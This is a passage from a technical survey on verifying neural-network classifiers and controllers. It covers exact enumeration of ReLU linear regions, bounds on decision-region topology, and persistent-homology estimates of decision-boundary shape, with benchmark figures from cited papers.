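TNODEV's results suggest that choosing the right input to split can matter more than restricting the check to the boundary. On a cartpole with 12 inputs, always halving the widest side of a cell led to a proof with 1,019 cells in 2.7 minutes. The tool can also multiply each side's width by a bound on the corresponding derivatives, to account for how strongly that input affects the system. With this rule, it needed only 32 cells and 56 seconds. A third rule, which estimates the effect of each split by running extra reachability computations, produced no proof in 54 minutes. The input and safe sets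 may differ from those of Liang and colleagues, so the 56 seconds are not directly comparable with their 7,400 seconds. Still, the run with 32 cells took 63 reachability computations, including those for cells that failed, while checking the boundary of a box with 12 inputs takes at least 24, one for each face.

For image classifiers, the number of faces is a much bigger obstacle. Sayed and colleagues also ran version 2.0 of the star-set tool NNV on two handwritten-digit classifiers that contain a neural ODE, allowing every pixel to change by up to half a step of its 8-bit value. Without cutting the input set, NNV proved that 49 of 50 images keep their label on the smaller classifier, in 10.8 seconds per image. On the larger one it proved all 50, in 166 seconds per image. Even if the classifiers met the conditions for a boundary check, the check would have to propagate 1,568 faces for each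 image. Assuming each face takes as long as the whole set, that would take almost five hours per image on the smaller classifier and three days on the larger one.

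## Mapping decision regions exactly in ReLU networks

A ReLU network divides its input space into finitely many polyhedra and is affine on each. A verifier can therefore try to list all the polyhedra, compute the network's output on each, and obtain an exact map of which inputs get which label. Unlike the boundary check, this method does not require the network to be an open map, and it shows the pieces and holes of a decision region as well as any unsafe inputs. But the number of polyhedra grows very quickly with the input dimension.

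### Linear regions and activation patterns

For a given input, each ReLU is either active (it receives a positive number and passes it on) or inactive (it outputs zero). The activation pattern is the list of these states, with 1 for active and 0 for inactive. All inputs with the same pattern form a linear region. Each neuron's state gives one linear inequality on the input, so the region is a polyhedron. The regions, together with the walls, edges and corners where they meet, form the network's polyhedral complex.

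Consider a network with two inputs and three hidden neurons,

f(x, y) = 1 − ReLU(−x) − ReLU(−y) − ReLU(x + y − 1),

which gives the label "positive" when f is above zero and "negative" otherwise. The neurons switch along the lines x = 0, y = 0 and x + y = 1. These lines enclose a triangle and cut the plane into seven regions. The eighth pattern, 111, would need x and y to be negative and their sum to be above 1, so it never occurs.

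| Pattern | Region | f on the region | Piece of the decision boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | x ≥ 0, y ≥ 0, x + y ≤ 1 | 1 | none |
| 100 | x < 0, y ≥ 0, x + y ≤ 1 | 1 + x | (−1, 0) to (−1, 2) |
| 010 | x ≥ 0, y < 0, x + y ≤ 1 | 1 + y | (0, −1) to (2, −1) |
| 001 | x ≥ 0, y ≥ 0, x + y > 1 | 2 − x − y | (2, 0) to (0, 2) |
| 110 | x < 0, y < 0 | 1 + x + y | (−1, 0) to (0, −1) |
| 101 | x < 0, x + y > 1 | 2 − y | (−1, 2) to (0, 2) |
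| 011 | y < 0, x + y > 1 | 2 − x | (2, −1) to (2, 0) |

The six pieces of boundary join end to end into a hexagon. It has six corners and six edges, and the matrix ∂₁ has rank 5, so β₀ = 6 − 5 = 1 and β₁ = 6 − 5 = 1. The decision boundary is therefore a single closed loop. The positive region is the inside of the hexagon, one piece without holes, and the negative region is one piece with one hole.

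In a deeper network, the surfaces along which neurons switch can bend. Suppose f were the input of a ReLU in a second layer instead of the final output. That ReLU would switch along the hexagon, which is straight within each region but bends wherever it crosses a wall. The hexagon would cut each of the six outer regions in two, raising the total from seven regions to 13. *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (Gaines and Bi, 2026) illustrates bending with an example of the same shape.

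### Exact Betti numbers from the corners

Computing Betti numbers requires knowing which polyhedra share which walls, edges and corners. Intersecting the polyhedra numerically is unreliable, because a tiny rounding error can make two that touch appear separate. The activation patterns are not enough either, because two networks can have exactly the same set of patterns but decision boundaries with different topology, as Masden (2022) proves in *Algorithmic Determination of the Combinatorial Structure of the Linear Regions*.

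Masden solves this by recording a third state, 0, for a neuron whose input is exactly zero. Every corner, edge and region then has a sign sequence of +, − and 0. In a network with d inputs, a corner has d zeros, an edge has d − 1 and a region has none. These counts hold for almost all weights, but fail in special cases such as three lines through one point.

In the example, f counts as a fourth neuron. The corner (−1, 0) has the sign sequence (+, 0, −, 0), and the corner (0, −1) has (0, +, −, 0). Replacing one zero in a corner's sequence with + or − gives the sequence of an edge that ends at that corner. Both corners lead to (+, +, −, 0), so they are the two ends of one edge, which lies on the decision boundary because the final sign is 0. The same rule gives all 21 edges and 13 regions from the nine corners. Masden proves that the corners' sign sequences always determine how the whole complex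 fits together.

The algorithm finds the corners layer by layer:

1. For every choice of d neurons in the first layer, find the point where all of their inputs are zero, and record the signs of the other neurons there.
2. In each region found so far, the inputs of the next layer's neurons are affine functions. Solve for the points where some of them are zero, together with enough earlier neurons to make d equations.
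3. Keep a point only if the remaining earlier neurons have the same signs there as in the region.
4. Repeat for each further layer, then select the corners whose last sign is 0 and compute the Betti numbers of the decision boundary from them.

The choice of equations to solve determines where the zeros are, so rounding does not affect them. The other signs are correct as long as the rounding error is small compared with the cells. Under that condition, the Betti numbers are exact.

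Masden used the method on random networks with two to four inputs and one or two hidden layers, drawing 50 networks for each combination of inputs, depth and width. Almost every decision boundary was simple. The table counts the separate parts of the boundary that extend to infinity:

| Inputs | Average, one hidden layer | Average, two hidden layers | Largest, two hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
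| 2 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 5 |
| 3 | 1.03 | 1.4 | 7 |
| 4 | 1.04 | 1.4 | 12 |

With one hidden layer, no network had more than three such parts. Closed parts like the hexagon appeared in 8.1% of the networks with two inputs and one hidden layer, but in fewer than 1% of those with four inputs.

Masden concludes that width makes the topology more complex only when combined with depth. The evidence is stronger for the effect of depth than for that of width. In networks with four inputs and two hidden layers, widening the layers from 5 to 8 neurons raised the average from 0.82 to 1.84, but with three inputs, widening them from 5 to 10 lowered it slightly, from 1.52 to 1.38. These networks were all untrained, so the results do not show how complex the boundaries of trained classifiers are.

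### Marching from region to region

Masden's method builds the whole complex before it gives any result. A safety check can often stop much earlier. The algorithm in *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* completes one region at a time:

1. Run the network on any input in the input set X and record the activation pattern.
2. Write down the inequality that each neuron's state imposes on the input.
3. Discard the redundant inequalities. To test an inequality a · x ≤ b, a linear program maximises a · x subject to all the others. If the maximum is at most b, the inequality is redundant. The inequalities that remain are the walls of the region.
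4. For each wall, flip the state of every neuron that switches there. This gives the pattern of the neighbouring region, which joins a queue if it is new.
5. Take the next pattern from the queue and return to step 2.

In region 110 of the example, the inequalities are x ≤ 0, y ≤ 0 and x + y ≤ 1. The first two imply x + y ≤ 0, so the third is redundant. The march therefore crosses only into 100 and 010, and skips the impossible pattern 111. Since walls connect all the regions, the march eventually reaches every one.

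To verify a property, the algorithm also checks each region for unsafe outputs. The network is affine on each region, so this check is another small linear-programming problem when linear inequalities define the unsafe set. If the algorithm finds an unsafe output, the property fails and the march can stop. If the march finishes without finding one, the property holds.

The paper tests this on φ₃, the head-on property of ACAS Xu, for four of the networks. All times are in seconds on a single core:

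| Network | φ₃ | RPM | Face lattice | Reluplex | Marabou |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N₁,₇ | violated | 0.01 | 6.66 | 2.15 | 0.70 |
| N₁,₈ | violated | 0.01 | 5.45 | 4.32 | 1.49 |
| N₃,₈ | holds | 19.72 | 9.35 | 231.28 | 40.13 |
| N₅,₆ | holds | 31.92 | 17.28 | 366.39 | 54.07 |

The face lattice method is also exact, but it processes the network layer by layer and gives no answer until it finishes. RPM was hundreds of times faster on the two violations and about half as fast on the two proofs. A time of 0.01 seconds suggests that RPM found an unsafe region almost immediately. How quickly it finds one depends on where the march starts and how common unsafe inputs are. N₁,₇ and N₁,₈ must be among the three networks on which Katz and colleagues did not check φ₃. For single properties like this one, branch and bound is now just as conclusive, since the best tools settle every ACAS Xu instance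 in the annual competition. An exact map is more useful when the user wants all the inputs that lead to a given result.

### Mapping backwards through homeomorphisms

One such task is finding the region of attraction of a controlled system, the set of starting states from which it settles at a given target. RPM starts with a small set around the target from which the system is certain to settle there, then computes which states lead into this set after one step, two steps and so on. Ten steps of a learned model are equivalent to ten copies of the network connected in sequence, which together form another ReLU network.

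For a learned model of an oscillator, the ten-step network has 33,946 linear regions. The one-step network, like several others the paper tested, is a homeomorphism, so the ten-step network is one too. The states that lead into a connected set therefore also form a connected set. The march can start inside that set of states and explore only regions that border a region already known to overlap it. It explored 2,735 regions and took 1 minute instead of 16. The one-sign determinant criterion for open maps would not justify this shortcut, because an open map that is not one-to-one can send several separate sets of states to the same set.

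The shortcut can miss part of a set when the map covers only a box of states. A connected set can leave the box and come back, so the part inside may be in several pieces, and the march finds only the piece it starts in. This is safe when estimating a region of attraction, because every state the march finds does settle at the target, but a list of unsafe inputs could be incomplete.

The largest example is an aircraft that steers along the centre line of a runway using camera images. One network predicts the image from the aircraft's sideways position and heading, another chooses the steering angle, and a third predicts the position and heading 0.2 seconds later. Together they form one network with two inputs and 93,298 linear regions for positions within 5 metres of the centre line and headings within 15 degrees. The system has two stable resting states and an unstable one. After 51 backward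 steps, the regions of attraction of the two stable states consisted of 13,805 polyhedra. The guarantee applies to the learned model, and to a real aircraft only to the extent that the model predicts the images and motion correctly.

An exact map can also reveal separate pieces that a single convex approximation would merge. The paper describes a learned model of a pendulum with a weak motor. In this model, the states from which some choice of motor force can keep the pendulum within fixed limits forever form three separate sets. Computing them took ten hours, although the network has only 217 linear regions.

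Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026) present a program in *Hyperlyve* that lists regions more than 150 times faster than competing tools. Inside each region of one layer, the neurons of the next layer switch along flat surfaces, so each region can be handled separately and many processors can work at once. The program also handles cases where many surfaces meet at one point, which Masden's method excludes.

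### Safety claims that an exact map settles

If linear inequalities define X and the unsafe set, a verifier can use a complete list of regions to decide the standard safety property, that every input in X gives an output in S. The method is sound and complete for the network as a function on the real numbers. It also works when there are several unsafe sets or an enclosed unsafe pocket, because the verifier checks every region instead of inferring safety from the boundary.

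The same map can also be used to calculate exactly how much any input can change before its label does, whereas an ordinary verifier would need a new run for each input. In the seven-region example, the input (½, ½) has the label "positive". If both coordinates can change by up to ε, the box around this input first touches the hexagon at (1, 1), when ε is ½, so the label stays the same for every smaller change.

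A map also shows the shape and size of a decision region, including whether it is in one piece, whether it encloses a pocket of another label, and what share of X it occupies. An ordinary verifier does not determine any of these directly.

### Bracketing the map with PREMAP

Many applications do not need every region. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PREMAP*, instead enclose the set of inputs that lead to a given output between two simpler sets. Suppose an input should count as acceptable when g(x) ≥ 0. The linear bounds that CROWN computes satisfy

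g̲(x) ≤ g(x) ≤ ḡ(x)

on a given cell. Every input with g̲(x) ≥ 0 is then certainly acceptable, and every acceptable input has ḡ(x) ≥ 0. These two inequalities define an inner and an outer polyhedron. The algorithm repeatedly splits the cell with the largest estimated gap between the true set and its approximation, either by halving the range of an input or by fixing the state of a ReLU. The user can stop at any time and still have a valid result.

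Zhang and colleagues compared this with an exact method from 2020 on a network that assigns positions to four parking spaces and on nine networks for aircraft collision avoidance. The percentages give the volume of each approximation relative to the true set:

| Task | Exact method | Inner approximation | Outer approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 13 polyhedra, 3,175 seconds | 4 polyhedra, 1.1 seconds, 94.5% | 4 polyhedra, 1.1 seconds, 108.1% |
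| Collision avoidance | 131 polyhedra, 6,363 seconds | 15 polyhedra, 10.8 seconds, 90.8% | 1 polyhedron, 1.0 second, 104.1% |

The comparison probably overstates how long an exact map takes. The parking network has two inputs and two hidden layers of ten neurons. In the RPM paper, a random network with the same input and hidden layer sizes has 166 linear regions. RPM listed 33,946 regions of a much larger network in 16 minutes, or about 35 per second. At that rate, an exact map of the parking network would take a few seconds rather than 53 minutes.

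PREMAP is most useful for networks that exact mapping cannot handle. For a classifier of handwritten digits with 784 inputs and six hidden layers of 100 neurons, it searched the box around an image for inputs guaranteed to keep the correct label. With pixel changes of up to 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, it covered essentially all such inputs with two polyhedra in 3 seconds. With changes of up to 0.09, it needed 563 polyhedra and about six minutes to cover 75%.

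These percentages are estimates from samples, though the inner polyhedra are guaranteed to contain only acceptable inputs. A high percentage does not mean the classifier is robust. In 784 dimensions, a box half as wide as another in every direction has only 2⁻⁷⁸⁴ of its volume, so a sizeable region of misclassified images can barely change the percentage. The two approximations also do not determine the topology, since the gap between them could contain a narrow bridge between two pieces, or a small hole.

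Zhang and colleagues use the inner approximation to verify claims about proportions, such as "at least 90% of the inputs in X give an acceptable output". The claim is true if the inner polyhedra fill at least 90% of X. To prove this, the verifier must compute or bound their volume rigorously, because random sampling gives only an estimate.

### How large the map can get

A network with N neurons and d inputs has very roughly Nᵈ linear regions, according to the RPM paper. For two of the paper's example networks, each with two inputs, this formula gives 400 and 1,600 regions, but the networks actually have 166 and 248. For a full ACAS Xu network, with 300 neurons and five inputs, it gives 2.4 trillion. The tests of φ₃ finished within 32 seconds because that property covers only a small part of the input space.

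A complete map is infeasible for networks that take images as input. Suppose the first layer has 100 neurons with linearly independent weight vectors, which requires at least 100 inputs. The inputs to the 100 ReLUs can then take any combination of signs, so all 2¹⁰⁰ sign patterns occur, and the first layer alone produces more than 10³⁰ regions.

The work per region stays moderate. Gaines and Bi prove that, for almost all weights, a region has on average at most 2d neighbours, however wide or deep the network is. In ACAS Xu, therefore, on average at most 10 of a region's 300 inequalities are walls, and the rest are redundant. Training may also reduce the number of regions somewhat. *Topological Signatures of ReLU Neural Network Activation Patterns* (Bosca, Tanweer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the number fell during training in a small network with two inputs.

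Even counting the regions is hard. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, first show that the literature uses six definitions of a linear region. They differ, for example, in whether two neighbouring polyhedra with the same affine function count as one region. A small network that computes max(−y, min(0, −x)) has between 3 and 7 regions, depending on the definition. In the hexagon example, all seven affine functions are different, and every definition gives 7.

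For networks with one hidden layer, Stargalla and colleagues prove that counting regions exactly is #P-hard under all six definitions, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. With two hidden layers, deciding whether the network has more than one region is NP-complete under the four definitions that depend only on the function the network computes. The proof turns a logical formula into a network that outputs zero everywhere if the formula has no solution, and has a small bump near each solution otherwise. With three or more hidden layers, no fast algorithm can estimate the number of regions even to within an exponential factor, under standard assumptions.

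These results apply when the number of inputs grows. If the numbers of inputs and layers are fixed, the time to list all regions grows only polynomially with the number of neurons.

### How many pieces and holes a network can create

A decision region cannot have more pieces than the network has linear regions, because the part of a decision region inside each polyhedron is convex when there are two labels. Depth strongly affects how close a network can get to that limit. Bianchini and Scarselli showed in 2014 that, for networks with sigmoid-type activations, the sum of all Betti numbers can be exponentially larger with many layers than with one hidden layer. Ergen and Grillo (2023), in *Topological Expressivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, proved bounds for ReLU networks and for each Betti number separately.

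Their construction works by folding. One layer can fold the unit square like a sheet of paper, so that several smaller squares each cover the whole square. The next layer folds the result again. Any pattern that the last layer draws on the folded sheet then appears in every small square. For d inputs and L hidden layers with n₁, …, n_L neurons, the number of folded strips along each axis is

M = the product of 2⌊nᵢ/(2d)⌋ for i from 1 to L − 1.

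If the last hidden layer has at least 4d neurons, some choice of weights makes the number of pieces grow at least in proportion to Mᵈ · n_L. The number of k-dimensional holes, βₖ, can grow at least in proportion to Mᵏ · n_L for each k from 1 to d − 1.

For example, suppose a network has two inputs and six hidden layers of eight neurons each. Each of the first five layers folds both axes into four strips, so M = 4⁵ = 1,024 and the square splits into 1,048,576 small squares. If the last layer marks one corner of the folded sheet, the marks from neighbouring squares join in groups of four, leaving more than 250,000 separate pieces. A single hidden layer with the same 48 neurons cuts the plane into at most 1 + 48 + 1,128 = 1,177 regions, so it can create at most that many pieces.

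Any method that lists every piece of such a decision region will take a very long time. Ergen and Grillo show that the Betti numbers stay the same under small changes to the weights, so the construction does not depend on perfectly tuned weights. However, these networks were designed to be complicated. Masden's random networks had far simpler boundaries, each with at most 12 unbounded parts.

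## Estimating pieces and holes from samples with persistent homology

When a network has too many linear regions to list, we can still run it on many inputs and record the labels. Persistent homology uses such a sample to estimate how many pieces and holes a decision region or its boundary has. The method works with any activation function and does not need the weights. The estimate is guaranteed to be correct only under conditions that are very hard to establish for a trained network.

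### Growing balls around seven points

Suppose six points are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, and a seventh lies outside it, 1.5 from the nearest of the six. Balls centered on the seven points all grow at the same rate.

| Radius of the balls | What happens | Pieces | Loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The points are separate | 7 | 0 |
| 0.5 | The six balls touch their neighbours and close a ring | 2 | 1 |
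| 0.75 | The seventh ball joins the ring | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | The six balls meet at the centre and fill the hole | 1 | 0 |

Persistent homology records the radius at which each piece or loop appears and the radius at which it disappears. A persistence diagram plots each feature as a point, with the radius of appearance on the horizontal axis and the radius of disappearance on the vertical axis. Here the loop is the point (0.5, 1). All seven pieces appear at 0. Five disappear at 0.5, one disappears at 0.75, and one never disappears. Features far above the diagonal exist over a wide range of radii and probably reflect the underlying shape, while those close to it are usually noise. With twelve points on the circle, the loop would appear at 0.26 instead of 0.5 and still disappear at 1.

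To compute this, a program replaces the balls with points, edges and triangles, and applies the rank formula for Betti numbers at each radius. The Čech complex includes a triangle when three balls have a point in common, and it always has the same pieces and holes as the union of the balls. The Vietoris-Rips complex includes a triangle when each pair of the three balls overlaps, which makes it much easier to compute but less accurate. In the example, it fills the loop at radius 0.87 instead of 1. Between those two radii, its triangles form the surface of an octahedron, so it has a cavity, although no set in the plane can have one.

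### Using two labels to find the boundary

The samples usually lie on either side of the decision boundary rather than on it. Studying each class separately does not reliably reveal the boundary's shape, because a class can have gaps unrelated to the other class. *Topological Data Analysis of Decision Boundaries with Application to Model Selection* (Ramamurthy, Varshney and Mody, 2018) gives an example in which one class has no loops and the other has two, but the boundary between them is a single loop.

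Their labelled Čech complex uses both classes together:

1. Label every sample. To study a trained network, use the labels that the network gives.
2. Keep each sample of class A that has a sample of class B within a chosen distance γ.
3. Build the Čech complex on the samples that remain.

These samples form a band along one side of the boundary. If they are dense enough and γ is small enough, the band has the same pieces and holes as the boundary.

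For practical use, Ramamurthy and colleagues propose a labelled Vietoris-Rips complex. To build it, they connect nearby samples of opposite classes, then connect any two samples that share a neighbour, then fill in the triangles and their higher-dimensional counterparts. One version uses the same distance limit everywhere, and another adapts the limit to each sample's distance from its nearest neighbours in the other class. On a synthetic boundary made of 25 circles of five different sizes, the first version found the circles in five groups, each at its own scale. The adaptive version found all 25 at similar scales, which makes them much easier to separate from noise.

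The researchers also tested the method on classifiers trained to distinguish two handwritten digits. They added up the numbers of pieces and loops over all scales to get a complexity score, and used it to choose an existing classifier for a new pair of digits. The data for 0 and 4 had a score of 479. A classifier trained on 0 and 9 had a score of 525 and labelled 96.1% of the images of 0 and 4 correctly, while one trained on 0 and 5 had a score of 1,058 and labelled 63.4% correctly. The difference could be due to the resemblance between 4 and 9 rather than to topology, although classifiers with scores similar to the data's also did better on average over all 45 pairs.

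It is unclear how much these scores depend on the networks. The paper's appendix lists identical values for the data and for the trained classifiers on all 45 pairs. The classifiers have an average accuracy of 99.6%, so they should mislabel about eight test images per pair. Those errors would almost certainly change some of the scores, so one set of values is probably a copy of the other.

### How dense the samples must be

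Recovering the boundary's topology depends on its reach, the largest distance τ such that every point closer than τ to the boundary has only one nearest boundary point. The reach of a sphere is its radius, and two parallel sheets 0.2 apart have a reach of 0.1.

In 2006, Niyogi, Smale and Weinberger proved a recovery theorem for smooth surfaces. Suppose every point of the surface has a sample within distance e, and every sample lies within e of the surface. If e is less than (3 − √8)τ, or about 0.172τ, the union of balls of a suitable radius around the samples has the same Betti numbers as the surface. Attali, Dal Poz Kouřimská and colleagues showed in *Tight Bounds for the Learning of Homotopy* (2022) that this constant is the best possible when a single number e bounds both distances.

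Ramamurthy and colleagues extended the theorem to labelled samples, but their version limits only the spacing of class A's samples, which is not enough. If class A fills a disc of radius 1, their conditions allow γ to be 1.1. Even samples at the centre of the disc are then within γ of class B, so the balls fill the disc and the complex has no loop, although the boundary is a circle.

Li, Dasarathy and colleagues (2020), in *Finding the Homology of Decision Boundaries with Active Learning*, use a condition that avoids this problem. Every boundary point must have a sample of each class within γ/2, and γ must be less than 0.172τ minus the width of any zone in which the classes overlap. A trained network gives each input only one label, so there is no overlap. The argument has two steps:

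- Around any boundary point, the two nearby samples are within γ of each other, so the complex keeps the one from class A.
- The straight line from any sample in the complex to a class B sample within γ crosses the boundary, so the sample is itself within γ of the boundary.

The theorem therefore applies with e = γ. The ball radius can be anything strictly between the two values of

((τ + γ) ± √(τ² − 6τγ + γ²)) / 2,

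a formula that both papers misprint. For τ = 1 and γ = 0.16, any radius from 0.46 to 0.70 works.

For a boundary of reach 1, each class must therefore have a sample within about 0.0858 of every boundary point. A network with ten inputs has a nine-dimensional boundary. A nine-dimensional ball of radius 0.0858 has a volume of about 8.3 × 10⁻¹⁰, so if part of the boundary is a flat cube of side 1, covering that part takes at least 1.2 billion samples per class.

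For the digit classifiers, which have 784 inputs, the same calculation gives a 1,488-digit number. Ramamurthy and colleagues used about 2,000 images per pair. Their scores may still describe how the classes meet near real images, but the recovery theorem does not justify them.

Random sampling needs even more points, because some places receive many samples before others receive any. *Learning Algebraic Varieties from Samples* (2018) gives the example of a four-dimensional surface with reach 1 and volume 1,000. The theorem for random samples requires about 1.59 billion points to guarantee a correct result with 90% probability, even if they all lie exactly on the surface. A network with five inputs, such as ACAS Xu, has a four-dimensional boundary.

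### Choosing where to sample

Most samples are far from the boundary and contribute nothing to the complex. Li and colleagues reduce the number of labels needed by choosing which samples to label. They connect nearby unlabelled points in a graph, then label points at random until they find two with different labels. Next, they repeatedly label the midpoint of the shortest path between points with different labels, until they find the edge where the label changes. They remove that edge and search for the next one.

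In a pool of a million points with 10,000 next to the boundary, the bisection steps need at most 210,000 labels. But the method first has to find every piece of the region by random search. If the smallest piece contains one point in a million, the bound on the number of random labels needed to find it with 90% probability is about 16 million. This matters for safety because the smallest piece may consist of unsafe inputs.

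On 2,000 synthetic points whose boundary consists of two circles, the method recovered the correct persistence diagram for loops after labelling half the points. "Correct" here means the diagram computed from all 2,000 labels, not from the true boundary. Li and colleagues then used the diagrams to choose among neural networks with one to six layers, after labelling 15% of a pool of real data. The table gives the test error of the chosen network:

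| Data | Random labels | Active, 3 neighbours | Active, 5 neighbours | Active, 7 neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banknotes | 43.2% | 43.2% | 37.3% | 10.6% |
| Digits 1 and 8 | 2.0% | 1.5% | 1.8% | 3.9% |
| Cars and ships | 31.9% | 30.6% | 30.6% | 31.9% |

The number of neighbours is how many other points each point connects to in the graph. Active sampling usually helped, but no setting was best on all three datasets, and one setting almost doubled the error on digits.

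Active sampling reduces the number of labels but not the density required of the pool, which would still need over a billion points per class in the ten-input example. Someone verifying a network has a better option, since they can run it on any input they like. Halving the line between two differently labelled inputs 20 times locates a boundary point to within a millionth of the line's length. For samples that lie exactly on a smooth boundary, Attali and colleagues proved that a spacing of (2 − √2)τ, or about 0.586τ, is enough. This greatly reduces the minimum number of samples needed to cover a flat piece of boundary of side 1:

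| Inputs | Reach | Samples near the boundary, per class | Samples on the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 3,742 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 37 million | 17,000 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.2 billion | 38 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 37 billion |

With 784 input dimensions and a reach of 1, sampling only the boundary would still require more than 10⁸³³ samples. Bisection also finds only the parts of the boundary that lie between inputs already known to have different labels.

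### Removing weakly supported pieces during training

Persistent homology can also simplify a classifier's boundary during training. In *A Topological Regularizer for Classifiers via Persistent Homology*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2018) consider a classifier whose label depends on the sign of a score f. They raise a threshold from the lowest score to the highest, instead of growing balls, and record when pieces of the set where f is below the threshold appear and merge.

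In an example from Chen and colleagues, the boundary has a long curve and two small loops of similar size. Inside the left loop, the score falls to −0.55. Along the lowest route from there to the other negative region, the score rises to 0.21. Lowering the score by slightly more than 0.21 along this route would merge the loop with the long curve, whereas filling in the loop would require raising the score inside it by more than 0.55. Chen and colleagues call the smaller number the robustness of the loop. The right loop has a robustness of 0.83.

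The algorithm calculates the score f at each point of a grid and adds the points in order of increasing score. When two pieces merge, it pairs the merging point q with the lowest-scoring point p of the piece that appeared later. A pair with f(p) < 0 < f(q) corresponds to a component of the boundary, whose robustness is the smaller of |f(p)| and |f(q)|. Running the algorithm again on −f finds the remaining components.

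The training penalty sums the squared robustness of all components except the most robust one. It pushes these components towards disappearing, while the ordinary training loss preserves those that many training examples support. The survey *Persistence-based topological optimization* (2026) still uses this method as its reference example for simplifying decision boundaries.

Chen and colleagues tested the penalty on kernel logistic regression, which is not a neural network. Replacing standard penalties with this one reduced the classifier's error from 31.4% to 26.8% on a kidney cancer dataset and from 19.1% to 12.6% on a molecular dataset, but raised it from 4.1% to 4.6% on congressional voting records.

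A simpler boundary is not necessarily safer, because a small component may correctly represent a rare case. The penalty also cannot remove an unsafe pocket that lies between grid points. For data with more than two dimensions, Chen and colleagues replace the grid with a graph of the training examples, which leaves larger gaps.

### Why the result is an estimate

The recovery theorem requires a known lower bound on the reach, and a single small pocket of unsafe inputs can make the reach tiny. Suppose the input set is a five-dimensional cube of side 1 that contains an unsafe ball of radius 0.01. A million random samples would all miss the ball with probability 99.95%. The surface of the ball is part of the decision boundary, so the reach is at most 0.01. Assuming a reach of 1 would rule out such a pocket in advance, but the verifier is supposed to determine whether one exists.

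Estimating the reach from the same samples does not help, because the estimate can miss a pocket that contains no samples. *Learning Algebraic Varieties from Samples* gives a formula for the reach as a minimum over all pairs of points on the surface. Its estimate uses only sampled pairs, so it can be too large but never too small if the surface's tangent directions are exact. *Optimal Reach Estimation and Metric Learning* (2022) studies better estimators, but they can also miss such pockets.

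A more basic problem for ReLU networks is that their decision boundaries usually have creases, and Attali and colleagues point out that a surface with positive reach must be smooth. Some points arbitrarily close to a crease have two nearest boundary points, so the reach is zero and no finite sample is dense enough for the theorem.

### High-dimensional inputs

With many inputs, the distances between samples also become less informative. In a 784-dimensional cube of side 1, about 95% of pairs of random points are between 10.9 and 11.9 apart. Most of the growing balls therefore start to overlap at almost the same radius, so real loops have little time to stand out. Images are not random points, but noise has a similar effect. *Persistent Homology for High-dimensional Data Based on Spectral Methods* (2023) adds noise to points on a circle. In two dimensions, the noise only makes the circle's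 loop disappear earlier, but in 50 dimensions the loop becomes indistinguishable from false loops. *Curse of Dimensionality on Persistence Diagrams* (2024) proves that the computed diagram can stop resembling the true one as the number of dimensions grows.

For this reason, some recent work on neural networks uses other tools. In *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026) argue that methods based on distances, including persistent homology, generally fail on high-dimensional decision boundaries. They instead estimate the size of the boundary by sampling inputs and searching near each one for a change of label. This estimate does not give the number of pieces or holes. In image classifiers with convolutional layers, smaller boundaries were associated with higher accuracy.

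In *A Quotient Homology Theory of Representation in Neural Networks*, Beshkov (2026) studies the shape of a network's outputs. In one example, a network maps an interval to a curve whose ends come close together without meeting, and persistent homology incorrectly detects a loop. Beshkov's method avoids this error by using linear programs to check whether the network sends different inputs to the same output. But it requires describing many linear regions, which takes too much computation for high-dimensional inputs.

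*Persistent Homology for Labeled Datasets* (2025) extends persistent homology to any number of classes and proves that small changes in the data change the results only slightly. This stability limits the effect of small errors in the samples, but does not reveal regions that the samples miss.

### What a guarantee would need

For boundaries with creases, the weak feature size can replace the reach. The weak feature size is the largest distance by which we can thicken a shape without changing its pieces or holes. The hexagonal boundary from the previous section has a reach of zero, but its weak feature size is about 1.06, half the distance between its two long parallel sides.

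Suppose every boundary point is within e of a sample, and every sample is within e of the boundary. Balls around the samples with radius slightly above e then contain a slightly thickened boundary and lie inside one thickened by just over 2e. Balls with radius slightly above 3e contain that second thickened boundary and lie inside a third, thickened by just over 4e. If 4e is less than the weak feature size, all three thickened boundaries have the same pieces and holes. The features that last from the smaller ball radius to the larger are therefore exactly the real ones. For the hexagon, 20 evenly spaced boundary samples are enough to prove that the boundary is a single loop.

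But the value 1.06 came from an exact map of the boundary, which already shows that the boundary is a single loop. According to *Cone fields and topological sampling in manifolds with bounded curvature* (2011), the weak feature size is positive for every shape defined by finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities, including the boundaries of ReLU networks. *Computing the Homology of Semialgebraic Sets I* (2018) notes that the proof gives no way to calculate a lower bound on the size. A guarantee would need such a bound for the network being verified and a proof that the samples come close to every part of the boundary.

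A proof that the score changes by at most L per unit of distance allows a weaker guarantee. If we divide the input set into triangles, or their higher-dimensional counterparts, of diameter at most h, and interpolate the score between their corners, the interpolated score differs from the true score by at most c = Lh. Two inputs with interpolated scores below −c therefore have negative true scores. If every path between them passes through an interpolated score above c, then every path also contains a positive true score, so the two inputs belong to different pieces of the negative region.

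This proves a minimum number of pieces. If c is 0.3 in the example by Chen and colleagues, the right loop must enclose a separate negative piece because its robustness is 0.83, but the left loop might not, because its robustness is 0.21. The same reasoning applies to holes that exist at both −c and c. *Topological consistency via kernel estimation* (2014) similarly compares two levels, because a tiny error at a single level can create or destroy a hole. *Function-Rips complexes in persistent homotopy theory* (2026) proves that, under extra conditions on the domain, a single family of Vietoris-Rips complexes is enough to estimate how the pieces and holes change with the level.

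The maximum number of pieces remains unknown, because small negative pockets can exist wherever the interpolated score is between 0 and c. They can be ruled out only if the interpolated score is above c throughout the part of the input set that is supposed to be safe. The limit on the score then already proves safety there, without persistent homology.

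## Testing whether a class region is in one piece and free of holes

Persistent homology needs far too many samples to recover the shape of a decision region in an image classifier. A more direct test is to search for a path between two images with the same label along which the label never changes, or for a surface that fills a loop of such paths. The results are estimates, and each successful search covers only one pair of images or one loop.

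### Joining two images by a path

Fawzi and colleagues found a path for every pair of images in the experiments described in the first section. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks*, give the details. Their algorithm has four steps:

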